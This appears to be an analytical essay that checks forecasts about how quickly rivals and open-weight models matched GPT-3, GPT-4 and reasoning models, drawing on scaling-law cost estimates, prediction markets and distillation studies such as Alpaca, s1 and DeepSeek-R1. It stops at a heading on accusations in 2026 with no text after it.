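Training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, or 3.15 × 10^23 for GPT-3. Adding 1% to either *N* or *D* therefore raises compute by the same amount. A design reaches a given loss with the least compute when an extra 1% of weights would lower the loss as much as an extra 1% of tokens, which happens when 0.34 times the first fraction in the formula equals 0.28 times the second. To keep the loss at 2.00, the fractions must be about 0.141 and 0.171, which means 15 billion weights and 1.17 trillion tokens. The run would take 1.05 × 10^23 operations, a third of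 GPT-3's total. Cottier put its cost at $290,000 for a developer with its own chips and $960,000 for one renting them at list price.

The saving shrinks if one uses a later version of the formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from a chart in DeepMind's paper and fitted the formula again, because the published numbers matched neither that data nor the paper's other results. Their version is approximately:

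*L* = 1.82 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2085/*D*^0.366

Repeating Cottier's calculation with these numbers gives about 41 billion weights, 780 billion tokens and 1.9 × 10^23 operations. The saving falls from a factor of three to about 1.6, and the cost estimates rise by about 80%. The revised answer is also closer to what DeepMind did with Chinchilla, the model it built to test its findings, which had 20 tokens per weight. The re-fitted formula gives 19 tokens per weight for a GPT-3 equivalent, compared with 78 from the original.

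LLaMA-13B provided a real test two months after Cottier's study appeared. Meta trained its 13 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens, which took about 7.8 × 10^22 operations, a quarter of GPT-3's compute. By both versions of the formula, this was too little to match GPT-3, yet LLaMA-13B beat it on most benchmarks. Neither version accounts for better data or better model design. Cottier's threefold saving was thus larger than the formula implies but smaller than what a good developer could achieve.

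### How many developers followed

Cottier used the threefold saving to forecast how many more developers would build GPT-3-like models by August 2024. Because wealth is very unevenly spread, cutting a price by two-thirds means far more than three times as many buyers can afford it, and Cottier guessed ten times as many. About ten developers had built such models between May 2020 and August 2022, so Cottier expected about 100 more if talent were no obstacle, and reduced this to 20 to allow for talent.

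Epoch AI's database can put bounds on the outcome, though it lists models rather than developers, and one developer may have many. In October 2024, two months after the deadline, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counted 127 models above 10^23 operations and 94 more that had probably passed that level, compared with 32 known by 2022. About nine in ten were language models, which leaves roughly 170 new language models. If only 20 newcomers had joined the original ten developers, those 30 developers would have averaged nearly six new models each, and with 100 newcomers the average would be about 1.5.

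An average of nearly six models is hard to believe. A few companies did build that many, and Meta had released a dozen downloadable models at this scale by April 2024. But Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, traced the 81 models they could confirm by then to 18 countries, and some newcomers, such as the financial data company Bloomberg, had built only one. The true number of newcomers was probably several dozen. If it was 50, the forecast of 100 was double the true number and the forecast of 20 was 40% of it.

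The correction for talent was therefore probably too large. Cottier's own ranking of causes suggests this may be because ChatGPT gave language models far more publicity than GPT-3 had, and investors became willing to pay for both chips and experienced staff. A forecast based only on the falling price of a training run left this out.

A fixed compute threshold also misses more of the models that match GPT-3 as training methods improve. LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 but falls below the threshold of 10^23 operations, so a developer whose best model matched GPT-3 with as little compute would not be counted.

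### Scoring the other forecasts

Cottier attached probabilities to several other forecasts, and three of them can now be scored, at least provisionally.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top three language model developers will publish less | 70% | Correct | 0.09 |
| Google will open-source fewer of its best language models | 65% | Correct | 0.12 |
| Within five years, a Western state agency will give an academic group at least $10 million to train a large language model | 10% | Arguably happened in 2025 | 0.81 |

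Developers quickly began to disclose less about their models. In all nine of Cottier's case studies, the developers had disclosed the model's design and training settings. OpenAI withheld these details for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google withheld the size of PaLM 2 two months later. By April 2024, Rahman and colleagues had listed 86 models that might exceed 10^23 operations but whose training details they could not confirm, compared with 81 whose details they could confirm. Claude 3, from the American company Anthropic, was one of the notable models whose developers disclosed too little.

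Cottier forecast that Google would open-source fewer of its best models. By the time Cottier wrote, Google had released the weights of T5 in 2019 and the Switch Transformer in 2021, but not those of LaMDA or PaLM. It has since kept its flagship Gemini models closed, which fits the forecast. The forecast would have failed if it had covered all of Google's models, because Google has released many open-weight models under the name Gemma since 2024.

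Both forecasts beat the Brier score of 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would get, but they mostly extended a trend that was already visible. The forecast about state funding went against the trend. Cottier based its 10% probability on intuition and a single example, the roughly $3 million that French agencies had given BLOOM. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million to a project in which the Allen Institute for AI and several universities are building open models for scientists. On a strict reading, this might not count because the institute, which leads the project, is a non-profit research organisation and not a university. The forecast would then remain open until late 2027.

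In another forecast that runs until the same date, Cottier gave a 70% chance that throughout the five years there would be at least one developer that could match the best language models within a year and wanted to spread the capability deliberately. This has held so far.

Cottier also expected that future leading models would be at least as difficult to replicate as GPT-3, but didn't give a probability or define difficulty. This was plainly right about cost, since GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million. But the number of models that followed is evidence against it. *Data on AI Models* identified over 30 models trained at GPT-4's scale by June 2025, 27 months after GPT-4's release, while Cottier's survey found only 12 successors to GPT-3 in the same length of time. Epoch AI probably searched more thoroughly than Cottier, and several of its models may share a developer, but the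 gap is large enough to be meaningful. More developers matched the leader's compute in the same time, even though doing so had become several times more expensive. Cottier had expected compute to remain the main barrier, and so recommended limiting access to it, but acknowledged being unsure how much companies would be willing to pay.

### Were large language models "undemocratic"?

Two weeks after Meta released OPT-175B, which it presented as democratising access, the technology writer Ben Dickson argued in TechTalks' *Can large language models be democratized?* (2022) that competition over large language models had reached a point where they "can no longer be democratized". Dickson expected training and running costs to grow, power to concentrate in a few wealthy companies, and more research laboratories to need partnerships with those companies. He also expected smaller companies to rent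 models through APIs because running their own was too expensive.

Dickson was right about the cost of building the best models and about partnerships. Anthropic, for instance, later took billions of dollars from Amazon and Google. APIs also became the usual way for businesses to use leading models.

The claim that smaller laboratories and independent researchers would find it ever harder to work on large models fared badly. By April 2024, Rahman and colleagues had found that 38 of their 81 confirmed models had downloadable weights. Most of these were closer to GPT-3 than to GPT-4 in training compute, and the largest, Falcon-180B from the United Arab Emirates, used about a fifth as much as GPT-4. People outside the big companies could therefore study and modify models at or above GPT-3's level, but had to wait for anything near the frontier.

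Dickson mistakenly equated the cost of access with the price of buying hardware, which researchers could instead rent by the hour. Dickson wrote in TechTalks that running OPT-175B took 16 V100 chips, equivalent to a machine costing about $400,000, which is too much for most independent researchers. Cottier estimated that generating 150 million words with BLOOM on rented hardware would cost about $240.

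Five days later, The Next Web reprinted the piece as *Don't expect large language models like the next GPT to be democratized* (2022). The forecast in its headline was narrower and better. The next GPT was GPT-4, and OpenAI never released its weights.

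## How soon were ChatGPT and GPT-4 matched, and who had expected it?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, a descendant of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The much stronger GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. OpenAI did not release the weights of either model. Over the next three months, two opposite forecasts about OpenAI's lead became famous. A Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI could stay ahead of freely available models, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience in India that it was hopeless to compete with OpenAI at training models.

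### The "no moat" memo

A moat is a lasting advantage that protects a company from its competitors. On 4 May 2023, in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published an internal Google document that an anonymous person had shared on a public chat server. Patel and Ahmad verified that the document was genuine but said they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) identified the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, and reported that the document had circulated inside Google since early April.

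Sernau wrote, "We aren't positioned to win this arms race and neither is OpenAI." Sernau expected the winners to be open-source developers, who had had a capable model only since early March, when the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked. Sernau thought their best chatbots were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT", and that open models "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI's unless OpenAI changed its stance.

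The argument relied heavily on a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Ordinary fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, can change every weight. One layer's weights might form a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. With LoRA, the developer freezes that grid, trains two smaller ones of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. The two smaller grids hold 65,536 numbers in total, 1/256 as many as the original.

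Sernau put the cost of such an update at about $100 for the most popular model sizes. Each update can change the grid only in a limited way (in this example, its rank is at most 8), but a hundred updates added together can have a rank of 800. Sernau therefore expected thousands of people making cheap improvements to small models to overtake companies that kept retraining giant ones from scratch.

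Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told The Verge that the memo was probably real, according to *That Google memo about having "no moat" in AI was real*. He said he disagreed with the memo's conclusions and hadn't read it in detail.

### What Altman called hopeless

Altman made his remark in early June 2023 at an event in New Delhi. Rajan Anandan, a venture capitalist who used to run Google's business in India, asked him whether an Indian start-up could build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. According to Tom's Hardware, Anandan gave the example of three very clever engineers with $10 million rather than $100 million.

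Dixit (2023), in *'Taken out of context'*, quotes Altman as replying that "it's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models". Altman added that it was the questioner's job to try anyway, and that he believed both things. CP Gurnani, head of the Indian technology company Tech Mahindra, replied on Twitter that he accepted the challenge.

On 10 June Altman objected that people had taken the remark out of context. In posts reproduced by DailyAI, he said the question had been about competing on $10 million, "which i really do think is not going to work". Back in India in February 2025, he said that staying at the frontier of pre-trained models was still expensive, according to Storyboard18. But he now thought that progress in distillation had made training small reasoning models "doable", though not cheap.

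### When rivals caught up

The table gives the earliest models with good evidence of a match. The lags run from public release to public release.

| OpenAI's model | First closed rivals | First open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, in ChatGPT (November 2022) | Claude, March 2023: under 4 months | Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023: 12 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus, February and March 2024: 11 to 12 months | Command R+, April 2024: 13 months, by users' votes; Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024: 16 months, by benchmarks |

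Meta's Llama 2 70B came close to GPT-3.5 in July 2023. It scored 68.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with GPT-3.5's 70.0%, but did far worse at programming. The French start-up Mistral released Mixtral five months later. In Mistral's own comparison, Mixtral beat GPT-3.5 on five of seven tests, though its lead on MMLU was only 0.6 points. It also ranked slightly higher than GPT-3.5 in the Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

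GPT-4 took longer to match, but then several companies caught up almost at once. Willison (2024), in *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, counted four models near or above GPT-4's level, all released within four weeks by different companies: Google's Gemini 1.5, Mistral Large, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Inflection-2.5. None of the four had downloadable weights. A month earlier, Willison had found no contenders. On 26 March, Claude 3 Opus took first place in the Arena from a version of GPT-4 that was newer and stronger than the original.

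The date when open-weight models matched GPT-4 depends on the test. In April 2024, Command R+, from the Canadian company Cohere, matched the original GPT-4 in the Arena. Voters there reward style and helpfulness as well as ability, so the benchmark results of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released on 23 July, are stronger evidence. Manifold's *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4* lists the Llama model's scores as 88.6% on MMLU, against 86.4% for GPT-4, and 96.9% on a set of school science questions, against 96.3%.

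The MMLU comparison slightly favors Llama, because Meta let its model reason step by step before answering, whereas GPT-4 was given a few solved examples first. But when Meta tested Llama with solved examples too, it still scored 87.3%.

### How the two forecasts did

Sernau was wrong about the state of open models in spring 2023. He cited a test in which GPT-4 judged the answers, a method he called suspect, and two comparisons by human raters. In one, raters preferred the open model Koala or had no preference more than half the time, which does not show parity because it counts every tie in Koala's favour. In the other, raters preferred an open model 48.3% of the time and ChatGPT 51.7%. On 30 September 2023, almost seven months after LLaMA leaked, the top five models in the Arena were still all proprietary.

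He was right that open models would quickly match a fixed target, since Mixtral matched GPT-3.5 about eight months after he wrote. But companies trained Llama 2, Mixtral, Command R+ and Llama 3.1 from scratch at great expense, which was the route he considered slow. Llama 3.1 has about 30 times as many weights as the 13-billion-weight models he praised. Stacked $100 updates helped adapt these models but didn't produce a match for GPT-4.

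The strongest support for the memo came from rivals with closed models, which the memo hardly discussed. Sernau wrote that Google had "no secret sauce" and could not keep secrets while its researchers kept leaving for other companies. Three of the four companies on Willison's list were start-ups founded by former researchers from DeepMind, Meta or OpenAI. The founders' knowledge and investors' money were enough to reach GPT-4's level in about a year.

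Sernau predicted that people "will not pay for a restricted model" when free alternatives are comparable in quality, but customers went on to pay OpenAI billions of dollars a year. Free models were seldom comparable to the best models on sale, because by the time one matched GPT-4, OpenAI was selling something better. Sernau had treated matching one OpenAI model as equivalent to catching up with the company. He also predicted that open models would eventually eclipse OpenAI's. He gave no deadline, and it had not happened by late 2026.

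One part of his advice, that Google publish the weights of its smaller models, looks good in hindsight. Google began doing so with Gemma in February 2024, and OpenAI released open-weight models of its own in August 2025.

If Altman meant that nobody could compete with OpenAI at training foundation models, he was proved wrong within nine months. Mistral is the clearest counterexample because it was two months old when he spoke. It raised €105 million that same month, and its chief executive said it trained Mistral Large for less than €20 million.

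If Altman meant that a tiny team could not do it with $10 million, as he said the day after Gurnani's tweet, the forecast has held up much better. Even Mistral had ten times that much. After DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.6 million, the entrepreneur Arnaud Bertrand called Altman's answer "pretty hilarious in retrospect", according to Tom's Hardware. But DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run, so it doesn't show what three engineers could have done with $10 million in total.

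Anandan had named the sum in his question, so the narrow reading isn't just an excuse made up afterwards. But Altman's answer was much broader than the question, and a listener could reasonably have taken it as a warning to anyone thinking of competing.

In 2023, both men overlooked the kind of company that caught up, one with experienced researchers and somewhere between $100 million and several billion dollars.

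### What Metaculus forecasters expected

*Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) opened on the forecasting site Metaculus in October 2023 and covered several years. It attracted 126 forecasters. The question resolved No for 2024 and Yes for 2025, and Metaculus annulled the part about 2026.

The crowd did very well for 2024, with a Metaculus score of 91.8, the same as a constant forecast of 94.5% for No. Metaculus scores a yes-or-no forecast as 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability given to what actually happened, and averages the result over the life of the question. On this scale, 0 matches a constant 50% forecast and 100 is a perfect score. The question was fairly easy, because it opened less than three months before its deadline.

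The 2025 result seems to have surprised people, but the evidence is thin. In December 2024, Metaculus displayed a 15% forecast for 2025, but in a column headed "Me", the label for a single user's forecast, so scoring it as the crowd's would be a mistake. A related conditional question is more informative, although it had only 18 forecasters. They gave a 20% chance of a frontier open-source model if AI did not win a coding competition in 2024. AI did not win, and Metaculus resolved the question Yes, which gives the forecast a poor Brier score of 0.64.

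DeepSeek released the weights of its V3 model on 26 December 2024, six days before the 2025 deadline, so forecasters who missed it may have been wrong by only a few weeks. By October 2025 the Metaculus community's forecast for 2026 was 64%. Metaculus annulled that part of the question later that month, so forecasts on it will not be scored.

Forecasters also did well at predicting when GPT-4 would lose first place in the Arena. *When will an LLM replace GPT-4 at the top* (NMorrison, 2023) lists a community estimate of 19 April 2024, 24 days later than the actual date. But if this was the last estimate before the result, news of Claude 3 heavily influenced it, and it is weak evidence of what people expected when the question opened in September 2023.

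Several other impressive figures are useless for the same reason. Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023) asked whether a model as capable as the original GPT-4 would be widely available for download before 2025. Metaculus' *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4* set a deadline two years later. Both resolved Yes with the community forecast at 99%, but forecasters may have reached 99% only after such a model had appeared.

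Metaculus' *Will a non-proprietary LLM be in the top 5* (2023), the question about the Arena on 30 September 2023, closed with the community at 1%. The community's average score of 66.2 is what a constant forecast of 21% would have earned over the five weeks the question was open. The community correctly thought this outcome unlikely, but overall it was much less sure than the closing figure suggests.

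### Four ways to spoil a question

Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, bet on many versions of whether an open model would match GPT-4. One of these, *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?*, attracted 73 traders and ended with no result. Its creator had required a better score on "at least X" major benchmarks and promised to specify X later, but never did. The creator also required a public "codebase", and traders couldn't agree whether Llama qualified, since Meta had published its weights but not everything needed to rebuild it. The market stood at 76% at one point, but that number mixed the chance of a capable model appearing with guesses about how someone would interpret the rules.

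The name "GPT-4" was also ambiguous. OpenAI kept replacing the model with stronger versions under the same name, so the level a rival had to match depended on the date. In Manifold's *Will an open-source LLM beat or match GPT-4*, the creator picked a specific test but not a version, and a trader asked, "Which GPT-4?" The market with no result didn't have this problem because its question specified the November 2023 version.

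A third difficulty is that benchmarks go out of use. The market on Meta's models required a higher average than GPT-4's on three named tests. Meta did not report a score on one of them, HellaSwag, probably because Llama had seen some of the questions in training. The creator resolved the market Yes anyway, using the other two tests and Llama's higher Arena rating. This was sensible but departed from the rule people had bet on. Manifold's *When will an open-source LLM be released with a better performance* was written to allow for such changes by accepting any three reasonably standard general benchmarks of the day.

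Manifold's *Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024?* had the clearest rules. A model had to score at least 86.4%, and it counted as open if people outside the organisation could get the weights, even if hackers had stolen them. The creator explained that the market was meant to track proliferation and malicious use, for which the licence hardly matters. But a trader pointed out that a model with 13 billion weights had technically passed already, because researchers had trained it on reworded test questions to show how easily a model could pass that way.

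Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a much vaguer forecast on 14 October 2023: "Open source AI models will soon become unbeatable. Period." A Manifold market, *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?*, let people bet on whether open models would be decisively more powerful or more cost-efficient than closed ones by the end of 2025. The market resolved No, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who disagrees strongly with LeCun, as judge.

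That was clearly right on power. On cost, some traders had a reasonable argument that open models such as Kimi K2 Thinking gave similar results for about a quarter of the price. But the rules required open models to dominate either the leaderboards or business spending, which is a high bar for cost-efficiency. LeCun's forecast was wrong if "unbeatable" refers to capability and "soon" means about two years.

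### Seven to ten models and very little moat

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, published seven predictions for 2024 and later claimed that all seven had come true. In the two about replication, he predicted "7-10 GPT-4 level models" and "very little moat for anyone".

A critic of Marcus used Epoch AI's database, which measures training compute rather than ability, to list 20 models trained with about as much compute as GPT-4. At least three may not count as 2024 models, since Inflection-2 appeared in 2023 and the public could not use OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro under those names until 2025. Without those three, the list has 17 models, still well above Marcus's range. Epoch AI listed 22 more models that might have used enough compute.

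Marcus's forecast was nearly right if one counts companies rather than models. The 20 models came from 11 developers, just above his range, and not all of their models were really as good as GPT-4. He may well have meant companies, because he also predicted that profits would be "split 7-10 ways". He replied to the critic that only about two such models had existed when he made the forecast and that his number had surprised people. That is a fair defence of the forecast's direction, but a forecast with a range should be scored on the range, and for models his was too low by a factor of about two.

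There is no agreed way to test Marcus's prediction about moats. OpenAI did lose its exclusive hold on GPT-4-level ability, and companies cut their prices. But a moat protects a business, and matching a model was not enough to build a business. On 7 March 2024, Inflection announced that it had nearly caught up with GPT-4. Two weeks later, Willison noted, Microsoft "sort-of acquired" the company, and its models seemed unlikely to develop further. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic stayed among the leaders. Marcus was right that technical leads would be short, but the record doesn't support the stronger claim that leading companies had little protection from newcomers.

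### Had open models always trailed by 24 months?

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, wanted people to make forecasts that could be proven wrong. On 25 November 2024, he published about 30 questions in *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024). Half asked for the probability of an event, and half asked for a range that the respondent was 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini promised to email participants every January from 2026 to 2030 to tell them how they were doing.

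One of Carlini's questions was about how long it takes for an open model to match the best closed model. In the question's introduction, which is copied in Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Delay from the best "closed-source" model release*, Carlini puts the delay between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B at two years and calls this gap "fairly consistent since GPT-2 was first trained". Under the question's rules, the delay runs from the day a closed model is available to a broad audience, such as anyone in the United States, to the day people can download an open model with at least the same average score on a diverse range of benchmarks.

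| Closed model | Open match | Lag under Carlini's rules | Lag from first announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | undefined | 6 months |
| GPT-3 | BLOOM, July 2022 | 8 months | 26 months |
| GPT-3 | LLaMA-13B, February 2023 | 15 months | 33 months |
| GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months | 16 months |

No lag in the table that follows the rules is close to 24 months. GPT-2 has no start date under the rules because the public never had access to the full model while it was closed. GPT-3's lag starts only in November 2021, when OpenAI dropped the waiting list for its API. Measuring from the GPT-3 paper instead gives about two years, but only if BLOOM counts as a match despite its weaker performance.

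Carlini may have been counting from the end of training. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, 23 months before Llama 3.1 405B came out. Counting this way makes sense because, as a trader on Manifold observed, companies have their best models internally for months before they release them. But OpenAI probably finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, which would make its lag at least 33 months. So no single way of counting gives a lag of about 24 months for both models.

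On another reading of the rules, the lag is much shorter. The forecaster is supposed to start from the best open model and find the earliest closed model that matched it. Llama 3.1 405B was better than the original GPT-4, so GPT-4 isn't the right comparison on this reading. One trader in the LeCun market thought Llama matched or exceeded GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. If no earlier closed model was as good as Llama, the lag was about ten weeks.

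Manifold's copies of the question suggest little agreement about the future. For 2027, traders expected a lag of 9.3 months and gave a 6% chance that it would exceed two years. For 2030, traders expected a lag of 21.6 months and gave a 62% chance that it would exceed two years. Only two people traded on the 2027 question and five on the 2030 question, so these figures are closer to a few personal opinions than to a crowd forecast.

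## How much can be copied by training on a stronger model's outputs?

Koala, one of the open models that the "no moat" memo praised in 2023, was trained partly on ChatGPT's answers, a method called distillation. If distillation could transfer everything a stronger model can do, a leading developer would stay ahead only until rivals had collected enough of its model's answers. Researchers have since tested how much distillation transfers several times, with very different results.

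### How distillation works

The developer first collects prompts, such as exam questions, programming tasks or chatbot requests from users, then sends them to the teacher and stores the replies. If the teacher is a reasoning model, a reply may include a reasoning trace, the working that leads up to the answer. Many developers throw out replies that turn out to be wrong. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the student on the remaining replies, so that it becomes more likely to give the teacher's reply to each prompt.

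At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. Let *q*(*v*) be the teacher's probability for token *v*, and *p*(*v*) the student's. A developer who can see all the teacher's probabilities can train the student to minimise

−Σ *q*(*v*) ln *p*(*v*)

which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A developer who has only the teacher's text knows which token the teacher picked, *y*, but not how likely the alternatives were. In that case, training minimises −ln *p*(*y*).

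Because the teacher picks each token *v* with probability *q*(*v*), the average of −ln *p*(*y*) over many replies approaches the full sum. Training on text alone therefore has the same target, but with more noise. Suppose a teacher would continue "Tomorrow will be" with "sunny" 50% of the time, "cloudy" 30% and "wet" 20%. A developer with access to the probabilities could read these figures directly, but one with only the text would need about 84 replies to estimate the 30% with a standard error of five percentage points.

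Companies that sell access to closed models usually hide these probabilities, so outsiders have to train on the text the models produce. Anyone with the teacher's weights can compute the probabilities, but using them is awkward if the student comes from another developer, because different models often divide text into different tokens.

Distillation saves a developer from paying people to write examples, and from some of the trial and error of finding out what works. It does not replace pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns language, facts and code from web pages and books, so the student model must already be pre-trained.

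### Alpaca and the "false promise"

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University showed in *Alpaca* how cheap the fine-tuning could be. They started with 175 human-written instructions and answers, and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, to generate 52,000 more for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model, which has 7 billion weights, for three hours on eight chips, which cost less than $100. Meta had used more than a thousand times as much compute to train the original model.

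The team's five student members compared the answers of Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. This is weak evidence that the two models are equally good, since with so few comparisons Alpaca's true win rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 58%. The team acknowledged that its test was limited, and noticed that Alpaca seemed to make up facts more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

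Two months later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such models much more thoroughly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned students with between 1.5 and 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly from conversations users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. They rated roughly 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

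The student models did far worse on standard tests of knowledge, programming and problem-solving. Training on ChatGPT conversations did not improve their scores on these tests and sometimes lowered them. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Student | Before imitation | After broad ChatGPT conversations | After questions resembling the test |
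|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

For the last column, Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of the test. Training the larger student on them closed nearly two-thirds of its gap with ChatGPT, while training it on tens of thousands of general conversations widened the gap.

The crowd workers had mostly rewarded style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA before imitation training did so 13% of the time and the best imitator 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT did when given the same prompt again. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. An imitator could therefore give a wrong answer that looked like one of ChatGPT's, and a rater without expertise or much time would miss the error.

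Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has. Starting from a larger base model improved results much more than adding imitation data did.

### Reasoning for $450 or less

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. By January 2025, three teams had distilled reasoning into much smaller open models, and this time these models improved on tests where style doesn't affect the score. One was the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, with 30 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Another was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions.

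| Student | Teacher | Training examples | AIME 2024, student | AIME 2024, teacher | GPQA Diamond, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1-32B | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3% | 50.0% | 56.8% |
| s1-32B | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 56.7% | 60.0% | 59.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 79.8% | 62.1% |

All three students started from versions of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 32 billion weights.

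NovaSky, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, fine-tuned its *Sky-T1* model in 19 hours on eight H100 chips for about $450, after discarding wrong answers from the training data. The model's score on AIME rose from 16.7% to 43.3%. NovaSky presented it as a match for o1-preview, which scored 40.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30. On GPQA Diamond, o1-preview scored 75.2%, far ahead of Sky-T1.

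*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) achieved a better result on AIME with only 1,000 training examples. The team started with 59,029 questions, collected reasoning traces from Google's Gemini, and kept questions that were hard, varied and well formatted. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $20 at the rental price quoted earlier for nanochat. The resulting model scored 50.0%. The team raised this to 56.7% with budget forcing, which meant adding the word "Wait" whenever the model began to end its reasoning too early. This often led it to check its work and correct a mistake.

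These scores are noisy because the test is small. The two teams measured the same starting model on the same 30 problems and got 16.7% and 26.7%, a difference of three problems. The gains of eight and nine problems are still too large to dismiss as noise.

The prices need more caution than the scores because they leave out the costs of earlier attempts, the base model, the teacher model and, for s1, generating 59,000 traces to choose 1,000.

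The cleanest measurement of how much a teacher model's outputs help comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six small models by fine-tuning them on text from R1. It also trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model without R1's text, using reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training reinforces whatever leads to correct answers. After more than 10,000 steps, this model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. The distilled model also scored higher in programming (57.2% to 40.2%) and on GPQA Diamond (62.1% to 55.0%).

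The smallest student model trained on R1's outputs, with 1.5 billion weights, shows how uneven the copying can be. It scored 28.9% on AIME, about three times the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not write out long reasoning. But on GPQA Diamond it scored only 33.8%, compared with 49.9% for GPT-4o and about 25% for random guessing. It had learned to work through competition mathematics but had not acquired the scientific knowledge of a much larger model.

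### Why the later students did better

The base model probably made the biggest difference. The Qwen model that the s1 team used scored 84.0% on a set of 500 competition problems before any distillation. It had already learned a lot of mathematics, and training on the traces made it work for longer, check its work and try other approaches. LLaMA-13B had much less existing ability for such training to draw on. This also explains why s1 gained 30 percentage points on AIME but only about 11 on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on factual knowledge.

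More data and a better teacher can partly offset a weaker base model. NovaSky found that student models with 7 or 14 billion parameters improved only modestly, but DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student reached 55.5% on AIME after training on 800,000 examples from R1. The teams used different teachers and versions of Qwen, so it is not known how much each change contributed.

The examples also have to cover the skill in question. NovaSky's model fell from 43.3% to 36.7% in mathematics when the group added programming examples, and recovered only after the group added harder problems of both kinds. Muennighoff and colleagues found that choosing 1,000 examples at random, or only for length or variety, gave scores about 30% worse on AIME than their own selection of 1,000. Training on all 59,000 examples was not substantially better than training on that selection.

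Reasoning traces seem to teach a student model more than finished answers do. A grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 data to be correct, yet the student still learned from them, presumably because it was learning how to work through problems. The quality of the teacher matters too. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how the s1 team later replaced Gemini's traces with R1's and reported a better model.

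Web pages now contain a lot of text from AI models, so a recent base model may have absorbed some of a teacher's habits before anyone deliberately trains it on that teacher's outputs. To check for this effect, DeepSeek repeated its reinforcement learning on a model released before o1, and that model still improved. Even so, this earlier exposure may explain some of the ease of distilling in 2025.

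### Erased advantage or superficial copy?

Gudibande and colleagues argued against a view then spreading in the technology industry, that cheap imitation would soon leave closed models with no advantage. That forecast failed, and the 2023 imitators were much weaker than they looked. A model trained on a stronger model's outputs (the student) can occasionally beat the stronger model (the teacher) on a particular test, especially if the developer filters out the teacher's mistakes, but even the good students of 2025 scored below their teachers on AIME.

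The opposite forecast, that imitation would remain superficial, held for about 20 months. A model that solves nine more competition problems out of 30 has learned more than the stronger model's tone, so people who took "false promise" as a permanent verdict were wrong.

Gudibande and colleagues' actual prediction was more careful and has held up much better. They wrote that, with the methods of the time, closing the gap would take either an "unwieldy amount of imitation data" or more capable base models. Better base models arrived, and distillation began to work. They also expected a company whose lead came from its base model to be harder to imitate than one that had only fine-tuned someone else's. The s1 result supports this, since 1,000 examples were enough to copy much of a skill that a developer had added after pre-training.

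### The accusations of 2026

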